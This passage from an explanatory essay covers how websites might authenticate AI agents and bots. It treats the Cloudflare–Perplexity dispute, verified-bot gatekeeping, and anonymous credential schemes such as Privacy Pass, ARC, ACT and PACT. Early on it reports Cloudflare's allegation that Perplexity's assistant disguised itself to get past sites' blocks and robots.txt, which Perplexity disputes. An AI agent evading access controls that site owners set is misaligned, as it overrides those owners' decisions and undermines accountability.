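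Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) disputed the facts, arguing that Cloudflare had counted unrelated traffic from Browserbase, a service that Perplexity used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also disputed the principle, arguing that its assistant differs from a crawler, which collects millions of pages in case someone wants them later. Perplexity said the assistant fetches a page because a person has just asked a question, and doesn't store the page or use it for training. It pointed out that Google also prioritizes the user over robots.txt when a person's request triggers the fetch. It warned of a "two-tiered internet" in which people's access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of their tools.

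The Browserbase explanation may account for much of the daily traffic, but it doesn't explain how Perplexity could describe the test sites. CyberScoop reported that a Perplexity spokesperson replied that Cloudflare's screenshots showed no access to content and that the bot "isn't even ours". Corral and colleagues said only that they recognised the traffic using a mix of machine learning and network signals, so outsiders can't check the larger figure. A signed request could have shown that the traffic came from Browserbase, but not which of its customers was responsible.

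Perplexity's argument about robots.txt is reasonable. People don't check that file before opening a page in a browser, and it isn't obvious that a tool opening one page for a person should have to. But the argument doesn't justify disguising the tool. Cloudflare's customers had also blocked Perplexity-User, the bot that Perplexity declares for requests from its users. If Cloudflare's account is right, Perplexity ignored a block meant for this kind of visit.

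Cloudflare's 2026 rules adopt part of Perplexity's distinction by letting site owners admit agents while refusing training crawlers. However, an agent must obey robots.txt to get verified status, and the definition makes no exception for a page fetched for one user. Cloudflare's documentation gives Perplexity-User as an example of an older bot category, but this doesn't establish whether Perplexity has regained verified status.

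### Who keeps the list, and who can join it

Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, made a more careful version of the gatekeeper objection in the same month. Nemethi supported signatures but objected to Cloudflare controlling which signers get the verified label. Operators had to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare removed bots that became inactive. New or specialised agents therefore started at a disadvantage. Nemethi called for a neutral directory.

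Cloudflare responds that it builds on open standards. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni write that "Cloudflare is one option, not the whole stack" and that the company has no privileged access. This response is more convincing for the protocol than for the list, since any website can check a signature without Cloudflare. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth", and a small developer whom Cloudflare wrongly rejects would suffer the same penalty.

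Cloudflare has made applying easier. In August 2026, Laxman reported in *BotBase for Operators* that yearly submissions had grown about sevenfold since 2023, and that automatic checks had replaced a fully manual review, so a bot that passes can enter the directory right away. Laxman also promised that rejected applicants would see the reason, but a later version of Cloudflare's *Verified bots* directs them to customer support because the dashboard doesn't show it.

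A person who runs an agent at home faces a different problem, loss of privacy. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one individual can be used to track that person. Lee and Becker acknowledge that their system may not reach beyond users "who can afford to be identifiable". Anonymous credentials such as PACT could help to include other users.

Signing is also voluntary. The draft is meant for honest operators, and nothing in it stops a dishonest one from abandoning a domain with a bad reputation and registering another. Cloudflare still runs its ordinary bot detection on unsigned traffic, so signatures reduce guesswork but don't eliminate it.

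Private keys can also leak, and a thief with a platform's key can sign requests as that platform. The draft provides no way to revoke the key at once. The operator has to remove the public key from its file and wait for each site to refresh its stored copy, which could take a day with the settings in Cloudflare's sample file. Short expiry times limit the use of a captured signature, but a thief with the key can keep making new ones. Cloudflare could remove the platform from its verified list, but that would also affect the platform's honest users.

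## Anonymous tokens for people and the agents they use

A signature identifies an agent's platform, so a shop that wants to stop one abusive customer of that platform may have to block all of its customers. The platform could sign separately for each customer, but sites could then track those customers. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) called this an unacceptable privacy risk and proposed anonymous credentials instead. An anonymous credential cryptographically proves one fact about a visitor, such as having passed a check, without revealing who the visitor is.

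### Why Cloudflare wants to stop sorting bots from humans

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (April 2026) begins with what site owners need to know: whether a burst of requests is an attack, whether a crawler sends back enough readers to justify the load it creates, and whether somebody is manipulating their ads. Knowing that a visitor is human doesn't answer these questions, because sites want to admit some bots and block some people.

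Cloudflare also assumes that people and their AI assistants may behave alike. It sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and a fan who books them by hand. Both make only a few requests and have good reason to stay anonymous. A large crawler makes millions of requests from known machines, and its operator can sign them with Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare concludes that sites should ask everyone else for proof of good behaviour, but not for identity.

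The argument works well for server load, because a server built for 100 requests a second must drop some when 200 arrive, whoever sent them. It works less well for a newspaper that relies on advertising, which needs a person to see the page, as Cloudflare accepts. An assistant also doesn't always behave like its user. A fan might check for returned tickets twice in an evening, while an assistant could check every second until morning. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that by November, Cloudflare was itself stressing that agents don't tire and can work in parallel.

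The conclusion also doesn't fully follow from the premises. Site owners want to know what a visitor intends, but a token can only certify past conduct or limit future requests. A thief with one stolen card needs very few requests and may have a clean record. Anonymous tokens could help against bulk abuse, but sites would still need their fraud checks, and Cloudflare still calls the ability to detect automation critical.

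### Decentralised, anonymous and accountable

Cloudflare also says that a site's access control can have only two of three properties: decentralised (no central body decides who takes part), anonymous, and accountable (misbehaviour has consequences). The open web is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can return under a new name. A "Log in with" button makes access decentralised and accountable, but a third party learns which sites its users visit. Anonymous and accountable access needs someone to set and enforce rules, and no widely used system offers it yet.

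Taken literally, "pick two" rules out Cloudflare's goal, because Cloudflare wants access to be anonymous and accountable and also calls decentralisation mandatory. Cloudflare concedes that it doesn't yet fully know how to build such a system. But "pick two" is only a rule of thumb. A system's rules need an enforcer, but there can be more than one. Cloudflare's closest precedent is the system of certificates that lets browsers recognise genuine websites. Many organisations issue certificates, and browser makers can stop trusting one that breaks the rules. A similar system for visitors would be partly decentralised, to a degree that depends on how easily new issuers could join.

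### How Privacy Pass hides who received a token

Privacy Pass, the protocol behind Apple's Private Access Tokens, already gives visitors anonymous tokens. Cloudflare has accepted them since 2019 and handles billions a day, mainly for services that hide their users' IP addresses.

The protocol has four roles. The client is the browser or agent trying to reach a site. The attester checks something about the client, the issuer signs tokens for clients that pass, and the site decides which issuers to trust. In Cloudflare's example, an AI platform is the attester. A user logs in, and the platform lets that user's agent collect, say, 100 tokens an hour from the issuer. The agent then uses one token per request.

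The tokens are unlinkable, so nobody, including the issuer, can match a token used at a site to the user who received it. This relies on a blind signature, which can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the issuer's private key is 7. To sign a number, the issuer raises it to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and dividing by 33, which should leave the original number as the remainder.

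The client picks a serial number for its token, 17, and a secret blinding number, 2. It multiplies 17 by 2 cubed to get 136, divides that by 33, and sends the issuer the remainder, 4. The issuer signs 4 and returns 16. The client divides 16 by its blinding number to get 8. This is a valid signature on 17 because 8 cubed is 512, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33.

The issuer has seen only 4 and 16, while the site sees 17 and 8. The issuer can't tell which token it signed, because a client with serial number 23 and blinding number 5 would also have sent 4. Real keys are hundreds of digits long. The site records each serial number so that nobody can use a token twice.

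This protection covers only the token. A site may still recognise a visitor by IP address, cookies, account or the timing of visits.

### A hundred tokens that nobody can cancel

Unlinkability makes tokens hard to cancel. In Cloudflare's example, a client receives 100 tokens and starts using too much of a site's capacity on its second request. The site can refuse that request, but the client still has 98 tokens that look like anyone else's. The site can't tell the attester which client is responsible. The issuer could withdraw its key, but that would cancel every other user's tokens too.

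Cloudflare describes two newer kinds of credential. With an Anonymous Rate-Limit Credential (ARC), the client contacts the issuer once and then derives its own single-use tokens, up to a limit at each site. If the limit is three, an agent can make three requests to a shop and three to a newspaper, and the two sites can't tell that the same agent made them. Each request to the shop uses one of three numbered slots. A fourth request would have to reuse a slot, which would produce a value the shop has already seen.

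ARC saves the client from collecting tokens one by one, but it doesn't solve the cancellation problem. With a limit of 100, the misbehaving client would still have 98 requests left at the first site and 100 at each of the others. Cloudflare suggests attaching an ordinary token to each request and supplying the next one only if the client behaves. But the client would then have to make its requests one at a time, and a refusal by one site would cut it off from all the others.

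An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) handles cancellation with a hidden balance. The client starts with 100 credits and proves that it has enough for a request without showing how many it has. The site accepts the old credential and returns a new one with 99 credits. If the second request looks suspicious, the site can deduct 50 credits, leaving the client with 49. If the request is plainly an attack, the site returns no new credential, and the client loses all its remaining credits.

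The proof uses binary numbers. The client proves that its balance is a sum of powers of two, such as 64 + 32 + 2 + 1 for a balance of 99, without revealing which powers are in the sum. A client that had overspent couldn't do this, because its balance would be negative and no sum of powers of two is negative.

Cloudflare measured what these methods cost. In the table, "ordinary tokens" are the faster of the two standard Privacy Pass types.

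| | Ordinary tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server time to issue 1,000 uses | 99 ms | 1.35 ms | 0.25 ms |
| Server time to check one use | 0.06 ms | 0.74 ms | 1.79 ms |
| Data the client sends per use | 96 bytes | 288 bytes | 1,867 bytes |
| Several requests at once | yes | yes | no |
| Site can cancel unused requests | no | no | yes |

The newer credentials take little computing time to issue but a lot to check. Over 1,000 requests, the server computes for about 0.16 seconds with ordinary tokens, 0.74 with ARC and 1.8 with ACT. A site would therefore choose ACT for the control it gives rather than to save time.

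### PACT

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a project Cloudflare announced on 22 June 2026, would build credentials of this kind into web browsers. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) lists Google, Mozilla and Microsoft as partners, and *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) adds Shopify.

Mozilla's *PACT* explains that bots do their damage by working at a scale no person could match. It would therefore be enough for a site to limit each visitor's requests, as long as visitors couldn't easily return as somebody new. To prevent that, the limit has to depend on something scarce, such as a paid subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing.

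An organisation that can confirm one of these things acts as an Anchor and gives the visitor's browser a few single-use tokens, called Endorsements. Galilee and colleagues suggest that sites could base this confirmation on logins, behaviour in an app or purchase history.

When a VPN customer visits the shop from the earlier examples, their browser already has some Endorsements from the VPN company. The shop's Moderator sets and enforces the limit. The browser spends one Endorsement with the Moderator and receives a Credential with a hidden balance, as in ACT. On later visits, the browser presents the Credential and the Moderator returns an updated one. The shop can be its own Moderator or share one with other sites.

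Mozilla wants the shop to learn only whether the visitor is below the limit. The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts supplied the Endorsement, but not which one, because the Anchor's identity would reveal a service the visitor uses. The Moderator therefore has to give all newcomers the same starting allowance, which in practice must be low enough for the least reliable Anchor on its list.

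Good behaviour can increase the balance. After abuse, the Moderator can reduce it or refuse to return a Credential, and this affects every site that shares the Moderator. A visitor without Endorsements would face a CAPTCHA or a login, as they might today.

An AI agent could carry its user's Credential, so the user would suffer if the agent misbehaved. But the site would not learn that it was dealing with an agent, so PACT would not help a publisher that wants only people to visit its pages with ads. Alternatively, the agent's operator could become an Anchor and vouch for its own agents.

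One unsettled problem is how to spot a careless Anchor when the Moderator can't see which Anchor vouched for whom. Mozilla proposes that browsers send encrypted reports, which a separate system would combine into a score for each Anchor without exposing individual visitors. Mozilla says many details remain open and the whole system needs rigorous privacy and security analysis. When Mozilla published the design, it had not submitted draft specifications to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) or to W3C, which sets standards for browsers. PACT still appears to be at the design stage.

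### Anonymity for bot operators

PACT is mainly for people and their agents. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies similar cryptography to bots in general, including crawlers. A bot's operator registers with an attester, which might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100. The bot then proves to each site that it holds a valid attestation, without showing the attestation, and receives an ARC for its requests there. The proof contains a value calculated from the site's domain and the current time period. If the bot asks the same site for a second ARC in that period, the proof contains the same value, so the site can refuse.

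The site normally learns which attester vetted the bot and can set a higher limit for attesters it trusts more. PACT would hide the attester. But the site doesn't learn the bot's identity, so it can't ban a particular operator or check its record. Rescorla and Barnes intend this because they don't want to make it easy for sites to discriminate against individual bots.

Site owners who relied on these credentials couldn't tell apart companies that share an attester. In the Perplexity dispute, if Perplexity and OpenAI had used the same attester, Cloudflare's customers couldn't have used the credentials to identify which company ignored robots.txt, or to ban one and admit the other. The attester could expel an offender, but would need other evidence to identify it.

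The draft describes itself as an early work in progress without significant security analysis. Its first version expired on 10 October 2026.

### When the platform hides the user

Cloudflare's post of 5 November 2026, *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, is about agents that run on a company's servers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Rijo reports that the post's author, Bryan Becker, lists 14 problems with such agents and argues that websites bear the burden of nearly all of them. For instance, a shop may have to deal with a disputed order, or an agent may read a publisher's articles without anyone seeing an ad.

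Becker's principle is that an intermediary shouldn't change the relationship between a user and a site, or their responsibilities for security. The site should be able to recognise the user, serve them and hold them accountable, as if they had visited directly. It should be able to hold the agent and its operator accountable too. Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to turn this principle into open standards, but did not name its members. Becker also argues that sites won't be able to block such agents once they make up most traffic, though Rijo points out that the post doesn't give their current share of traffic or a date for when they will reach a majority.

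Cloudflare also offered an interim tool, the Hashed User ID, which lets a site block one abusive customer of an agent platform and keep serving the rest. A hash is a scrambled version of some data, and the same input always gives the same hash, so the site can recognize the same account when it returns.

This solves the shop's immediate problem, but with less privacy than PACT is meant to provide. The ID has to stay the same across requests to be useful, so it links a user's requests even without a name. If a platform gave every site the same ID for a user, the sites could combine their records. Using a different ID for each site would prevent that.

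In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what identifying them means for the people they act for. The shop may only need to know that a customer has not abused the site before, which an ACT could show without a lasting ID.

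### Resale, gatekeepers and approved devices

People could sell or share anonymous credentials, and a site would struggle to notice. Rescorla and Barnes warn that a bot could collect many credentials if registration is cheap, and that two bots could exceed their limits by dividing sites between them. The main defence is the cost of acquiring many credentials. If each one allows 100 requests and costs an assumed 10 cents, an operator would pay $1,000 for the 10,000 credentials needed to make a million requests. That might deter a comment spammer but not a ticket tout. Mozilla therefore wants Endorsements to be hard to accumulate, and a Moderator could cancel Credentials after abuse.

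A few issuers could also end up controlling access. Mozilla accepts that sites may choose only well-known Anchors if they can't judge new ones, and that large Moderators would risk centralisation. Rescorla and Barnes note that a small number of attesters would be simplest for bot operators. The cryptography adds to this pressure because ARC and ACT, in their current forms, require the issuer and the site to share a private key, so a credential from Cloudflare works only at sites behind Cloudflare. Cloudflare says that versions anyone could check are possible, but would require more resources.

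Mozilla replies that each site would choose its Moderator and each Moderator would choose its Anchors, so a newcomer wouldn't need a dominant company's permission. But a new Anchor would be of little use until popular Moderators accepted it, and Cloudflare would be an obvious Moderator for its many customers. The objection that Cloudflare's list of verified bots makes it a gatekeeper for bots would then apply to people as well.

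The third objection is that sites could start to demand approved devices. Cloudflare itself warns that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties." Tokens that now show someone solved a CAPTCHA could later show that they own a recent phone. Mozilla gives two precedents. Web Environment Integrity, which Google abandoned in 2023, would have let sites check a visitor's browser, operating system and device. Apple's Private Access Tokens depend on hardware that Apple controls.

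Cloudflare replies that sites already block shared proxies and demand logins, and that without anonymous proofs they will rely more on fingerprints and accounts. It also proposes testing any new method by whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device or browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. Cloudflare writes that "we should stop" if checks by particular device manufacturers become the only workable signal.

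PACT passes this test in principle, because it doesn't require special hardware and visitors without Endorsements can still use a CAPTCHA or a login. A person with a home-made browser and no account at a trusted Anchor would depend entirely on those fallbacks. But some users of unusual browsers already report endless Turnstile loops, and sites have reason to make their checks harder as agents get better at passing them.
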